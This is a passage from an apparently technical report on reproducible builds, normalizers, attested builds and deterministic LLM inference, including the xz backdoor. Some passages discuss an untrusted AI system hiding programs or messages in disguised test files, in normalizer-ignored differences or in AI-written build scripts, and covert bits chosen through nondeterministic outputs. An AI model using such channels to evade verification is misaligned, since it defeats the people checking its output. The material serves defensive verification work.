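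Compilation still worked for 83.7% of the versions, and 94% of those were still identical, so about 79% of apps that had once passed the test passed it again. Missing dependencies, usually libraries that had disappeared from the internet, caused 76% of the compilation failures, and missing source code caused another 10%. The note-taking app Joplin compiled but did not match, probably because it had picked up a different version of one library.

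The difference from Nix is likely due to how the two systems keep their build inputs. Checking a build years later requires archived copies of the source code, the compiler and every library, because a list of names and versions is not enough once the files are gone. A check that fails that late is also hard to interpret, since the cause could be tampering or just a changed library.

The study does not show how many apps are reproducible in the first place. Reproducible Builds (2026) reported in June that two out of three apps on IzzyOnDroid, another source of Android apps, were now reproducible.

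### Programs that report their own hash

A cloud computing user may want to know which program is running on somebody else's machine. A trusted execution environment is a part of a processor that isolates a program even from the computer's owner. When the program starts, the processor hashes it and signs the hash, so that a hospital, for example, can check the program before sending it patient records. The hash identifies the program, but it only helps the hospital know what the program does if someone can compile inspected source code and get the same hash.

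In *They don't care about this*, Wilde, Gutfleisch and colleagues (2026) studied 115 deployments of such software from a public list of open-source projects and from Microsoft's and Google's cloud marketplaces. Only 27 provided both source code and a hash or binary to compare a build with. They reproduced seven of these from public documentation and three more with help from the developers. The other 105 of the 115 deployments (91%) were not reproducible.

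The obstacles were mostly mundane:

- Microsoft's CCF matched only when the build ran in a directory named /_w/CCF, which the documentation did not mention.
- Versions of two common server programs, NGINX and MongoDB, created a new security certificate during each build and included it in the hash.
- An older version of Secret Network, a blockchain that promises private contracts, contained a signature made with a key that its developers keep secret. Users could read the source code but had to take the developers' word that the running program matched it.

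Three of the seven projects that used a build system designed to fix the versions of all dependencies were reproducible, compared with three of the 57 that had no stated build system. The numbers are small, and developers who care about reproducibility may be more likely to choose such tools. In interviews, ten of 12 developers said that reproducibility was not a priority or that they did not consider it at all. Debian has spent more than a decade on the same technical problems, so the 91% failure rate seems to reflect a lack of interest more than a lack of known solutions.

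### What a rebuild would have caught in xz

A rebuild can expose a binary that does not match its source code, but not a backdoor in the source code itself. The backdoor found in March 2024 in xz, a compression program that most distributions include, was an intermediate case.

A contributor using the name Jia Tan spent about three years gaining the trust of xz's maintainer and then published two releases, 5.6.0 and 5.6.1, that contained a backdoor. Administrators use ssh to log in to machines remotely, and on Debian and Fedora the ssh server indirectly loads a library from xz. The backdoor changed one of the server's functions so that anyone with a particular key could run commands on the machine. Andres Freund, a developer at Microsoft, found it while investigating why ssh had become half a second slower.

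Malka (2025) explains in *How NixOS and reproducible builds could have detected the xz backdoor* that the attack had two parts. The malicious machine code was in the project's public repository, disguised as compressed test files, where it did nothing by itself. The script that extracted it and added it to the library was only in the release tarball, the archive of source code that a maintainer prepares for each release. Distributions commonly compile from these tarballs. Few people examine how they differ from the repository, because they often contain extra generated files.

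Whether a rebuild would have caught the backdoor depends on which source code the rebuilder used:

| What the rebuilder does | Result |
|---|---|
| Compiles the same release tarball as the distribution | Both libraries contain the backdoor, and the hashes match |
| Compiles the repository and compares the result with the distribution's | Only the distribution's library contains the backdoor, and the hashes differ |
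| Compiles the repository, if the attacker had put the script there too | Both libraries contain the backdoor, and the hashes match |

Debian's rebuild service uses the source code listed in the .buildinfo file, so it would have confirmed the backdoored package as a faithful build.

Malka tested the comparison in the second row on NixOS, the distribution based on Nix. At first the two libraries were identical, because the backdoor installed itself only under conditions that NixOS did not meet. After he set a variable that the script looked for, the library from the tarball was 258 kB instead of 210 kB and contained an extra function known from the attack. Such a comparison therefore finds only changes that affect the build on the system where it runs.

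Comparing the tarball with the repository would find any change, but it would also flag many harmless generated files. Developers can avoid these false alarms by making the tarball reproducible, as the PostgreSQL database project has done, or distributions can compile straight from the repository. Neither was common at the time. In a preliminary check of about 61 Debian packages that popular internet servers depend on, *On the critical path to implant backdoors* (2024) found only ten that used the tarball GitHub generates from the repository.

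Another way is to restrict what a build may read. *Build Code is Still Code* (2026) presents Foreman, a tool that warns when a build stage opens files it should not need. Given the rule that compiling xz should not involve the test files, it identified the two files that held the malicious code. The rule is sensible, but its designers wrote it knowing how the attack worked, so the test does not show how often such rules would catch a previously unseen attack.

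Source code from an untrusted AI system could contain similarly disguised test files. A deliberately corrupted compressed file looks like random data, so a reviewer cannot tell whether it also contains a program or a message. A receiver could refuse data files that people can't read and ask instead for a short program that generates them.

### Few users check, but a few may be enough

Some security experts, including Tavis Ormandy, think reproducible builds are not worth the effort. Ormandy argues that the only way to verify a binary is to compile the source code yourself, which already gives you a binary you can trust. If you would rather trust someone else to check it, he says, you could download their binary instead.

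*Reproducible Builds* (2024), a blog post by the maintainer of the Rust language in the openSUSE distribution, reviews 78 attacks on software suppliers from a public catalogue. Reproducible builds might have detected three of them, and other defences were available for all three. In about 30, the attackers inserted malicious code into the source code. The post also notes that making builds reproducible takes a great deal of developers' time and that every check requires compiling the software at least twice.

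The count is probably somewhat too low. According to the post, reproducible builds would not have helped against the attack on the software company SolarWinds in 2019 and 2020, because a compromised build machine would keep producing the same compromised result. But malware on that machine swapped a source file during compilation, so building the original source code on a clean machine would have given a different binary. Only the company could have done this, because the software was not open source. The post is still right about its main point, that attackers have more often targeted source code, and making binaries easier to check gives them another reason to do so.

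Ormandy's argument is correct for a person acting alone, but a distribution sends the same package to millions of people. If one honest rebuilder gets a different result and publishes it, everyone can learn of the problem, including users who never compile anything. Reproducible Builds (2026) describes the goal as letting several third parties agree on whether a build was compromised. Even Ormandy, as quoted in a reply on the project's mailing list, *You don't need reproducible builds*, accepts that with reproducible builds a malicious vendor would have to publish the source code of any compromised binary. Downloading from a trusted third party instead would only move the trust to that party, whereas with several rebuilders an attacker has to corrupt every one that a user relies on.

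This protects users only if there are enough rebuilders and somebody acts on their results. Levsen counts five or six rebuilder installations for Debian, about five for Arch Linux and one for Fedora. He asked his audience to set up more so that users don't have to put all their trust in him. For Nix, Malka and Engelen (2026) present *Lila*, which spreads the work among volunteers. Whenever a participant's computer compiles a package, it signs the hashes of the recipe and the result and sends them to a shared database. The database had more than 150,000 reports when they wrote, but it still runs on one central server.

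A published mismatch also comes too late for anyone who has already installed the package. An installer could instead wait for confirmation, and a developer has released a first version of repro-threshold, a program that connects rebuilders' results to Debian's installer. If a computer installed a package only after three out of five rebuilders confirmed it, an attacker who controlled Debian's build machine would have to corrupt three rebuilders as well. But three broken or hostile rebuilders could also block a good update, and the user would need exceptions for the few per cent of packages that nobody can reproduce, which attackers would then target.

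Rebuilders are also not fully independent of one another, because they all install the compiled tools listed in the .buildinfo file from Debian's archive. A compiler with a backdoor like Thompson's would therefore give them all the same bad result. *Reproducible Builds and Insights from an Independent Verifier for Arch Linux* (2025) describes a complementary effort, bootstrappable builds, which tries to minimize the compiled programs needed to start a build. The developers of Guix, a distribution similar to NixOS, have gone furthest. They start from a 357-byte program, small enough to check by hand, and use it to build a series of increasingly capable tools that ends with a modern C compiler.

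## When two builds differ: normalized comparison and attested builds

A rebuild that doesn't match the published file proves little, because most mismatches have innocent causes such as timestamps. One response is to remove the differences that seem harmless and compare the rest. Another is to have protected hardware record how the build happened, instead of comparing outputs.

### Taking an archive through a normalizer

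Suppose a developer publishes a small Java program as a zip archive with three files, and someone rebuilds it from the same source code. The compiled code is the same, but the archives differ in several other ways:

| | Published | Rebuilt | After normalization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order of files | manifest, Main, Util | Util, manifest, Main | Main, manifest, Util |
| Date of each file | 4 March 2026 | 9 June 2026 | 1 January 1980 |
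| Compression | fast | thorough | none |
| Builder's name in the manifest | alice | rebuilder | line removed |

A normalizer does the following to each archive:

1. It unpacks the files, so the compression settings no longer matter.
2. It sorts the files by name.
3. It replaces every date with a fixed one and clears the record of who owned the files.
4. It deletes the builder's name from the manifest, a file with details about the archive, and sorts any lists in it whose order has no effect.
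5. It packs the files again without compression and hashes the result.

The two hashes are now identical, and they would still differ if anyone had changed a byte of the compiled code. But changing the dates or file order would not change the hash. The order of 100 files can carry 525 bits, and their dates can carry about 2,400 more, even if they all fall within one year, because the zip format records dates in steps of two seconds. Anyone who installs the published archive receives those bits.

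*No Snake Oil* (Dietrich and White, 2026) defines two packages as equivalent exactly when their normalized versions are identical. Any normalizer defines a valid equivalence relation this way, but the claim that equivalent packages always behave the same needs justification. Packages that behave the same need not be equivalent, since no program can decide in general whether two programs behave alike.

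### How many mismatches disappear

In July 2025 Google announced OSS Rebuild, which rebuilds popular Python, JavaScript and Rust packages without involving their developers (Suozzo, 2025, *Introducing OSS Rebuild*). According to Google, it normalizes the rebuilt and published copies of a package before comparing them, and publishes a record of each successful rebuild (quoted in Willison, 2025, *23rd July 2025*).

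*Causes and Canonicalization of Unreproducible Builds in Java* (2025) tested OSS Rebuild's normalizer on 12,283 Java archives that had not matched when rebuilt. The normalizer made 1,165 (9.5%) match. Chains-Rebuild, a version extended for Java, made 3,036 (24.7%) match. One of these was a release of the logging library slf4j, where the zip metadata and the order of a list in the manifest differed. OSS Rebuild fixed only the metadata, while Chains-Rebuild also sorted the list.

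Another tool, jNorm, normalizes the compiled code itself. For example, older Java compilers subtract one number from another while newer ones add a negative number, and jNorm converts both to the same form. Of 898 archives with differences in compiled code, it made 267 match, left 478 different and crashed on the other 153. Its developers had reported success on up to 99% of files, but they had changed only the compiler version and built everything on one machine. Using both tools brings the total to 3,303 archives, or 26.9%.

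Dietrich and White studied popular Python packages without platform-specific machine code. They rebuilt them with OSS Rebuild and with Oracle's macaron, and then compared the results using their own normalizer, daleq4py:

| | macaron | OSS Rebuild |
|---|---|---|
| Releases attempted | 10,449 | 10,449 |
| Rebuilt | 7,106 | 5,908 |
| Identical to the published file | 1,092 | 1,131 |
| Rebuilt from source code that matches the published package | 5,960 | 5,541 |
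| Of these, equivalent after normalization | 3,588 | 4,374 |

They report success rates of 60.2% and 78.9% among releases with matching source code. Among all rebuilds, the rates are about 50% and 74%, compared with 15% and 19% for identical files. The rates are probably higher than for Java because these Python packages contain source code, with no compiled code to vary. The Java study also started only with archives that had already failed to match.

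In *AROMA+*, Keshani, Rahmati and colleagues (2026) compared Java packages file by file, without a normalizer. Of the 600 packages they tried to rebuild, 72 matched completely and 236 partly. In one group of 100, whose developers had not set a fixed build date, 39 failed to build, 8 differed only in details such as file dates, and 26 differed only in the manifest or a similar generated file. Normalization could therefore produce a match for up to 34 of the 61 that built.

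A rebuilder can sometimes recreate an input instead of ignoring it. For one package that differed only in its timestamps, Keshani and colleagues set the build machine's clock to the time of the original release and got an identical file.

### What an ignored difference can hide

The rules of these normalizers are public, so an attacker can look up which differences they ignore. Chains-Rebuild deletes two generated files, git.properties and pom.properties, before comparing archives. But a Java program can read any file in its own archive, so someone who controlled the original build could put harmful instructions in git.properties and the comparison would still succeed. The source code would also have to include a routine that reads and follows those instructions, but it might look like an ordinary routine for loading settings.

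jNorm deletes a file named module-info.class because it contains version numbers, but that file also determines which parts of a program other code may use. *Causes and Canonicalization of Unreproducible Builds in Java* itself warns against normalizing away the names of development branches. They follow no fixed pattern, so a rule broad enough to catch them might also remove something meaningful.

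A normalizer can be flawed even when its rules are sound. A zip archive may contain two files with the same name, and the normalizer might read one while the installer uses the other. Android had a similar flaw in 2013, when its signature check and installer treated duplicate files differently. There is a related risk in daleq4py, which adds its own entries for file hashes to its description of a package. An attacker could put entries with the same names in the package's metadata to make a malicious package look harmless, so the tool renames such entries and issues a warning.

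Comparisons can also miss a file. Keshani and colleagues warn that current Java tools check each rebuilt file against its published copy but don't look for published files that the rebuild lacks. An attacker could therefore add a malicious file without changing any existing one.

Go's macOS toolchains show that even one exception to exact matching can be hard to trust. macOS won't run the toolchain without a signature that Apple accepts, and rebuilders can't reproduce the signature because they don't have Google's key. Cox explains that Google's checking program therefore removes the signatures before comparing executables, but requires every other file to match exactly.

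Andrew Ayer, who independently rebuilds Go's toolchains, reused Google's code for removing the signatures. In *I'm Independently Verifying Go's Reproducible Builds*, he admitted that he had "no clue what it's doing" and wondered whether it might strip out a backdoor. This was awkward because his checks were meant for people who suspect Google. He asked for a review by someone who knew macOS binaries, and later added that he had learned enough about them to be confident in the code.

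### Defending the rules

The best defence of a normalization rule is an argument that the difference it ignores cannot matter. For example, a Python package contains a list of its files' hashes, so changing any file also changes the list. daleq4py ignores the list, which is safe because it computes the hashes itself.

daleq4py also ignores comments in Python code, which have no effect when the code runs. This rule is slightly weaker, because a Python program can open its own source file and read the comments. An attacker could hide data there if the program's code already did so. Dietrich and White reviewed their rules carefully but did not prove them with a machine-checked proof.

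Fewer comparison rules are easier to review. Go relaxes the exact match for only three kinds of download: the macOS archive, the macOS installer and the Windows installer. Debian's packagers run a program called strip-nondeterminism before they publish a package. Users then install the normalized file, so the comparison doesn't have to ignore any differences. Someone who has rebuilt a package can get the same protection by installing the rebuilt copy instead of the published one, though macOS would reject an unsigned copy.

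A tool can also record why it ignored each difference. daleq4py breaks a package down into simple facts and labels each result with the rules and facts that produced it, so a reviewer can trace how the tool reached that result. For example, the label R1[R2[F1,F2],F3] means that rule R1 produced the result from fact F3 and from what rule R2 derived from facts F1 and F2. The labels leave out some of the conditions that the rules check, and Dietrich and White have not yet tested how well engineers can use them.

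Exact comparison can also weaken security. More than four in five of the Python rebuilds that had a published file to compare did not match it exactly. Reviewers who get that many false alarms start to ignore them and may miss a real attack. Normalization also makes it possible to compare builds made with different versions of the build tools. Agreement between those builds is better evidence against a corrupted tool like Thompson's compiler than agreement between two builds made with the same version.

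A coarser equivalence relation generally makes more outputs match but also lets more variation through. Ignoring which of ten well-known build tools made a package lets the producer encode about three bits in the choice of tool, plus more in the version number. Ignoring comments lets the producer add text of any length. A receiver worried about hidden messages as well as backdoors should count the bits each rule lets through, because a rule that ignores only differences that don't affect the program's behaviour may still leave room for a long message.

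### Signed statements from protected hardware

An attested build avoids the comparison. Arko and Asad (2026), in *Kettle*, describe a system that runs builds inside a trusted execution environment, as some cloud services do with their programs. Here the hardware isolates a whole virtual machine, which is a simulated computer with its own operating system. A build goes as follows:

1. The client names an exact version of the source code and sends a random number that it has not used before.
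2. The host, which is the computer that runs the build, starts the virtual machine. The processor hashes each layer as it loads, from the firmware and operating system to Kettle itself, and combines the hashes into one value called the launch measurement.
3. Kettle fetches the source code and libraries and checks the libraries against hashes that the developers recorded in advance.
4. Kettle runs the ordinary build and hashes the output.
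5. Kettle writes a document that lists the source code, libraries, tools and output. The processor signs a report that contains the launch measurement, the hash of this document and the client's number.

To check the result, a user confirms that the signature comes from a genuine AMD or Intel processor and that the launch measurement belongs to a known release of Kettle. The user then compares the document's hash with the one in the report, and the downloaded file's hash with the one in the document. The user doesn't need to repeat the build, so it doesn't need to be deterministic.

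Users need a way to link the launch measurement to source code, as with any signed hash of a program, so Kettle's developers make the virtual machine image reproducible. *Attestable Audit* (2026) similarly requires that such a builder be either open source and reproducible or available as a public binary. Only the builder then has to be reproducible, and it can attest to builds that are not. The source code can stay secret, because the signed statement in *Attestable Audit* contains only its hash. But the receiver then learns only that the program came from source code with that hash, and has to rely on someone else to inspect the source code.

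Arko and Asad, who work for the company that makes Kettle, consider its assurance about as strong as that of a reproducible build. This seems too generous when the party under suspicion owns the computer. Their threat model covers attacks through software but excludes an owner who probes memory or tampers with the processor. They also acknowledge that researchers have found flaws in the firmware of such hardware before and will find more. Anyone who doubts a reproducible build can repeat it on a different manufacturer's hardware, while the signature on an attested build depends on one manufacturer.

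The build is another weakness, because it runs scripts that come with the source code. Arko and Asad claim that these scripts cannot interfere with Kettle's record, but Kettle writes the record inside the same virtual machine that runs them. A script that took control of that machine could presumably ask the processor to sign a false document. An earlier design by Hugenroth and colleagues runs the build in an inner sandbox to prevent this, and Kettle's developers plan to add one. Until they do, relying on Kettle would be unwise when an untrusted AI system has written the build scripts.

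A third way to verify a build without repeating it uses cryptography instead of special hardware. *Verifiable Provenance of Software Artifacts with Zero-Knowledge Compilation* (2026) proposes that the producer supply a proof that a specific compiler turned a specific source program into the binary. This removes the need to trust a chip manufacturer, but such proofs usually take far more computation to produce than the work they verify.

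Attestation still lets the producer choose among correct outputs. If a compiler's output varies from run to run, the host can repeat the build until the file's hash begins with the bits it wants to send, as a dishonest signer can do with random numbers. Every run would produce a truthful signed statement. The client's random number does not prevent this, because the host can start many builds with the same number and return only one. A deterministic build gives the same file every time, so a receiver who wants to remove this choice still needs determinism.

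## Repeatable AI inference: getting the same answer from the same model

Anyone who runs a language model for other people can also rerun it until they like the result, since these models normally pick their words partly at random. Turning off the randomness does not fully prevent this, because the model's arithmetic also varies from run to run.

### How a language model produces text

A language model is a fixed calculation with a very large number of constants, called weights, which its developers set during training. It handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it returns a score for every token that could come next. A serving program turns the scores into probabilities, picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Engineers call this process inference.

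A setting called the temperature, T, controls how strongly the program favours high scores. The probability of a token with score s is proportional to e^(s/T). Suppose only three tokens could follow "The weather today is":

| Token | Score | Probability at T = 1 | Probability at T = 0.5 | Probability at T = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| sunny | 2 | 66.5% | 86.7% | 100% |
| cloudy | 1 | 24.5% | 11.7% | 0% |
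| wet | 0 | 9.0% | 1.6% | 0% |

At temperature zero the program always takes the token with the highest score.

A random choice can be repeatable too, because the computer generates its random numbers from a starting value called a seed, and the same seed always gives the same numbers. According to Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues in *DiFR* (2025), most serving programs draw a random number for each token, multiply it by the temperature, add it to the token's score and pick the token with the highest total. If the random numbers at temperature 1 are −0.3, 1.2 and 0.4, the totals are 1.7, 2.2 and 0.4, and the program picks "cloudy". However, according to *The Token Not Taken* (2026), a seed fixes only this randomness, so the scores can still change.

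### Why the scores change

Computers store most of the numbers in these calculations in floating-point format, which keeps a limited number of significant digits. With three digits, 1,230 + 23.4 comes to 1,250. Adding a small number to a large one can leave the large one unchanged, so the order of addition can affect the result. In an example from Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a computer that adds 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracts 10²⁰ gets 0. If it subtracts 10²⁰ from 10²⁰ first and then adds 0.1, it gets 0.1.

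Models usually run on graphics processors (GPUs), which add many numbers in parallel. A GPU that repeats the same matrix multiplication on the same data gets the same bits every time, and the usual calculation for producing text has no step whose result depends on which part of the chip finishes first. Horace He and his colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, therefore argue against the common explanation that answers vary because finishing order changes the order of addition.

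The main cause they identify is batching. A server processes several users' requests together, and the number in each batch depends on how busy it is. GPU programs, called kernels, divide up the work differently for different batch sizes. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CoRun*, illustrate this with a kernel that adds up rows of four numbers on two cores. Take the row 1000, 4, 4, −1000, whose true sum is 8, and keep three digits at each step:

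- If the row is alone, the kernel splits it between the cores to keep both busy. It computes (1000 + 4) + (4 − 1000), which rounds to 1000 − 996 = 4.
- If there are four rows, each core takes whole rows and adds from left to right. It computes ((1000 + 4) + 4) − 1000, which rounds to 0.

What other users wrote usually doesn't affect the answer to a request. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) reports that the batch size could change a result, but the content of neighbouring requests never did. Mixture-of-experts models, which send each token to a few specialized parts of the network, may be an exception. Karvonen and colleagues note that other requests can affect which parts a token uses.

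A server can also change how it computes a single request. It may process a long prompt in pieces, or reuse stored results from an earlier request that began with the same words. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) examines this reuse by sending requests one at a time, which rules out batching as the cause of the differences. It also cites a study in which changing only the serving software shifted benchmark scores by up to 16.6 points.

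### 1,000 answers about Richard Feynman

In September 2025 He and his colleagues measured the effect by giving Qwen3-235B, a large model with public weights, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and generating 1,000 tokens each time. They got 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared only 78 times. All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" as Feynman's birthplace and eight with "New York City".

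Both statements are true, and the two scores were presumably so close that rounding decided between them. Small differences like this grow because each new word depends on the earlier ones. *LLM-42* (Gond, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) compared answers from a smaller model with and without batching. The answers often matched for hundreds of tokens, but after the first mismatch the rest of the text usually diverged almost at once.

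An outsider who knew only the model, prompt and temperature would have to accept any of the 80 answers. An operator could choose among them, and that choice could carry about six bits of information.

The fix was to replace the kernels with batch-invariant ones, which add each request's numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. For example, a kernel combining 1,000 stored items always cuts them into three pieces of 256 and one of 232, instead of dividing them according to how many cores are free. In the example with four numbers, a kernel that always split the row would return 4 every time, though 4 is still wrong. With the new kernels, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical.

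The batch-invariant kernels were slower. In a separate test with the smaller Qwen3-8B, a server took 26 seconds to produce 1,000 short answers with its ordinary kernels, 55 seconds with the first batch-invariant version, and 42 seconds after He and his colleagues improved one kernel.

### What serving software offers in 2026

The widely used serving programs vLLM and SGLang both adopted the idea, but neither turns it on by default. vLLM's *Batch Invariance* describes the feature as a beta that may slow the server down. Even with it on, according to vLLM's *Reproducibility*, results repeat only on the same hardware and vLLM version. The hardware and version are therefore relevant inputs, like the compiler version in an ordinary build.

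Qin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Vosti*, tested how well these modes work. They varied the batch size, the way the server divided prompts, the reuse of stored results, and whether the model was reading a text or writing it. In each of 784 comparisons per model, they checked whether every score for the next token matched bit for bit:

| Serving program and mode | Matches for Llama 3.1 8B | Matches for Gemma 3 4B |
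|---|---|---|
| vLLM, default | 282 | 78 |
| vLLM, batch-invariant, FlashAttention 3 | 784 | 209 |
| vLLM, batch-invariant, Triton | 784 | 447 |
| SGLang, default | 269 | 130 |
| SGLang, deterministic, FlashAttention 3 | 784 | 291 |
| SGLang, deterministic, Triton | 402 | 338 |
| Vosti | 784 | 784 |

FlashAttention 3 and Triton are alternative kernels for one part of the calculation. The test is strict, because tiny differences between scores often don't change the chosen token. vLLM's list of tested models includes Llama 3.1 but not Gemma 3. An operator who turns on a deterministic mode may be wrong to assume that it works for every model.

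Qin and colleagues built Vosti, a system that never changes kernels in response to load. They used proof software to verify that scheduling and stored results cannot affect the scores, but the proof assumes that some parts, such as the compiler for the GPU code, work correctly. Vosti produces text faster than vLLM's batch-invariant mode but more slowly than SGLang's deterministic mode.

Estimates of how much deterministic inference slows a server vary widely. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of 34% and recommends the deterministic mode mainly for debugging. Zhao and colleagues measured throughput losses of up to 74% on larger models. Gond and colleagues found that one deterministic request slowed all the others in its batch. Throughput with 11 requests fell from 931 tokens a second to 415 when one of them had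 to be deterministic.

Several newer methods avoid most of this slowdown. Zhao and colleagues noticed that many fast kernels give the same result when the batch size is fixed. Their system therefore processes each prompt alone and, during generation, fills every batch to a fixed size with dummy requests. One generation step took 33 milliseconds, compared with 88 with batch-invariant kernels and 19 with no guarantee. Gond and colleagues' server generates text at full speed, recomputes it in fixed-size blocks before releasing it, and goes back to the last matching token if the results differ. More than half of the requests needed no correction. The Chinese AI company DeepSeek wrote its own batch-invariant kernels for training and inference, and reports in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) that they add very little overhead.

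### Checking an answer by running the model again

A checker with the same weights, hardware and software as the provider can rerun a request and compare the results, as with a reproducible build, if the arithmetic is deterministic. The finding that the text of other requests in a batch doesn't affect the output suggests that a checker who knows the original batch's size and shape could fill it with placeholder requests, without seeing other users' data.

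Providers often have different hardware or won't accept the slowdown. Karvonen and colleagues therefore designed a check that tolerates rounding errors:

1. The provider and the checker agree on the model, the settings and a seed, and the provider sends its answer.
2. The checker feeds the prompt and the whole answer into a trusted copy of the model. This gives the scores at every position in one pass, typically with three to five times the throughput of writing the text.
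3. At each position, the checker adds the random numbers from the shared seed to the scores and finds the token with the highest total. If the provider sent a different token, the checker records the gap between the two totals.
4. The checker averages the gaps over many tokens and flags the provider if the average exceeds a threshold, which comes from honest runs on several kinds of hardware.

In the weather example, "cloudy" has a total of 2.2, and a provider who sent "wet" would have a gap of 1.8. Rounding alone can change the winner only when two totals are almost equal, so a mismatch from an honest provider normally has a tiny gap.

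Across three models, more than 98% of tokens matched exactly. To compare methods, Karvonen and colleagues considered only thresholds that wrongly flag at most 1% of honest batches. How much text the checker needs depends on what the provider did:

| Deviation | Tokens needed for reliable detection |
|---|---|
| Weights rounded to 4 bits each | 100–500 |
| Wrong seed | 100–500 |
| Stored intermediate results rounded to 8 bits | 1,000–5,000 |
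| Temperature 1.1 instead of 1.0 | A few thousand on matching hardware, but unreliable for one of the three models on mixed hardware |

A 1% error rate would produce about ten false accusations in 1,000 checks of honest providers, so a checker would want to repeat a failed test before acting on it. Averaging over a long answer can also hide a few replaced words. Karvonen and colleagues simulated a fault that replaced about one token in 100 with a random choice among the most likely ones, and found that scores giving more weight to rare large gaps detected it better.

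The tolerance gives the provider back some of the freedom that the seed removed. If 2% of the positions in a 1,000-token answer have two acceptable tokens, the provider could encode roughly 20 bits by choosing between them, while requiring an exact match would allow none.

Another kind of check compares fingerprints made from the model's intermediate calculations. *TOPLOC* (2025) reports that such fingerprints detected every change of model, prompt or precision in its tests. Karvonen and colleagues found that its single threshold misses smaller changes, such as rounded weights. Their own version detected 4-bit weights from two tokens. Only the check with a shared seed tests whether the model generated the text, because a fingerprint shows only that the model processed it. The provider could have produced the text some other way and then run it through the model.

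All these checks need a trusted copy of the weights, which outsiders don't have for most commercial models. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) concluded that ordinary users can't reliably use software to catch a determined provider who substitutes another model, and favoured protected hardware that signs a record of what it runs. Cryptographic proofs could in principle replace both the hardware and the second run, but Karvonen and colleagues cite a system that takes about 44 minutes to prove a single token from a model with 7 billion weights.

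Even with public weights, the checker has to know which file the provider used. To save memory, people often run a quantized copy, with the weights rounded to fewer bits, but the developer's signature covers the original. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (2026) reports that different builds of llama.cpp, a program for running models on ordinary computers, could produce different quantized files from the same weights. One compiler setting removed the differences on every platform tested, with a negligible loss of quality, but it was still not the default in September 2026. The paper proposes that whoever quantizes a model should sign a list of every input, so that others can repeat the quantization.

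### How far training can be repeated

Training repeats a similar calculation over a huge number of steps, adjusting the weights slightly each time, so an early rounding difference affects every later step. Some training kernels add numbers in the order in which cores finish. PyTorch, the most common framework, has a mode that replaces such kernels with repeatable versions, or stops with an error if it has none. According to *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026), the mode's guarantee covers only one release on one platform.

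Within those limits, exact repetition is possible. LMSYS reports that two independent reinforcement learning runs, in which a model learns from scores on its own answers, produced identical curves for Qwen3-8B. The team had to use an older attention kernel and turn on deterministic settings in several libraries.

Repeating a result on a different machine is harder. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024) reports successful replication between every pair of three NVIDIA GPU types. Random number generation also needed care. With the same seed, five types of GPU generated identical lists of up to 40,960 numbers, but at 40,961 the oldest gave a different result.

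*OPEN-1B* (2026) publishes a training run along with software for checking any of its steps on NVIDIA GPUs, ordinary processors or Apple computers. *CertiSum* (2026) presents a training method that gives identical results on AMD and NVIDIA GPUs, even when the work is divided among them differently. It uses 4-bit numbers, whose products have few digits. If the running total has room for every digit, nothing is rounded and the order of addition does not affect the result. CertiSum checks where this holds and uses special exact kernels elsewhere. It is often faster than training in the common 16-bit format.

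AI developers have their own reasons to want repeatable inference. In reinforcement learning, one program usually generates the answers and another updates the weights. In an experiment at Thinking Machines Lab, training collapsed partway through when the two programs' arithmetic differed and nothing corrected for the difference, but ran smoothly when their results matched bit for bit. Repeatable arithmetic may therefore spread even if few customers ask for checks.

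### The weights still decide

Together, these methods can tie an answer to the model and inputs that produced it. The operator publishes a hash of the weights in advance and records the prompt, settings and seed with each answer. Anyone with the weights can then repeat the calculation and detect whether the operator switched to a cheaper model or edited the text.

The receiver has to control the seed, because an operator who chooses it can try 1,000 seeds and send the answer they prefer, which will still pass the check. SGLang's *Deterministic Inference* shows how to get five different jokes from one prompt by using five seeds, each of which gives the same joke every time. The record must also include any instructions the operator adds to the user's question, since these can change the answer.

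Repeatability limits the operator's influence over an output far more than the model's. If a network contains 1,024 groups of mutual acquaintances, a deterministic model asked for one will name the same group every time. The weights determine which group it names, and rerunning the model cannot show whether that choice was arbitrary or served some purpose, or whether the answer is right. Qin and colleagues point out that a system could meet their definition of determinism while always returning the wrong scores.

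Repeatability doesn't make an answer canonical. "Tell me about Richard Feynman" and "Who was Richard Feynman?" would probably get different answers, each of them repeatable, so whoever words the question has some influence over the answer. A receiver can remove that influence by fixing the wording in advance, but the model would still have no rule for choosing between "Queens, New York" and "New York City".

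Go's compiler also picks one of many valid outputs, but it follows rules in source code that people can read and change. A programmer can find the line that put one variable before another in a binary. Nobody can read a model's weights as a list of rules, and rerunning the model confirms that it produced an answer without explaining why. The compiler must also preserve the meaning of the program it translates, while a model answering an open question has no such constraint.

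Repeatable training would narrow this gap a little. Outsiders could confirm that a set of weights came from particular data and a particular training recipe, much as a rebuild links a binary to its source code, and could detect weights altered afterwards. But although a reviewer can often predict what a program will do by reading its source code, someone who read all of a model's training data still couldn't predict which of several correct answers it would give.

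## Programs written by AI: how far source code can be normalized

A receiver who can't predict which of several correct programs a model will write could try to convert them all into one form. If "the same" means "behaves the same", no canonicalizer can do this for every program. Two programs behave alike if, for every input, they give the same output or both run forever. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can decide, for every program P, whether P eventually stops. A canonicalizer for behaviour would make that decision possible. Take any P and write two short programs:

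- One runs P, ignores its output and then prints 0.
- The other just prints 0.

They behave alike exactly when P stops, so comparing their canonical forms would answer Turing's question.

Every behaviour has a natural representative, the shortest program that produces it, with ties broken alphabetically, but no algorithm can find it in every case. Practical normalizers therefore use a stricter rule and count two programs as the same only if certain edits that don't change behaviour turn one into the other.

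### Normalizing one function step by step

This function, written in Go, counts how many readings from a sensor are above a limit:

```go
// countAbove tallies the readings over the limit.
func countAbove(readings []int, limit int) int {
    total := 0;   n := len(readings)
    for i:=0; i<n; i++ { if (readings[i] > limit) { total += 1 } }
    return total
}
```

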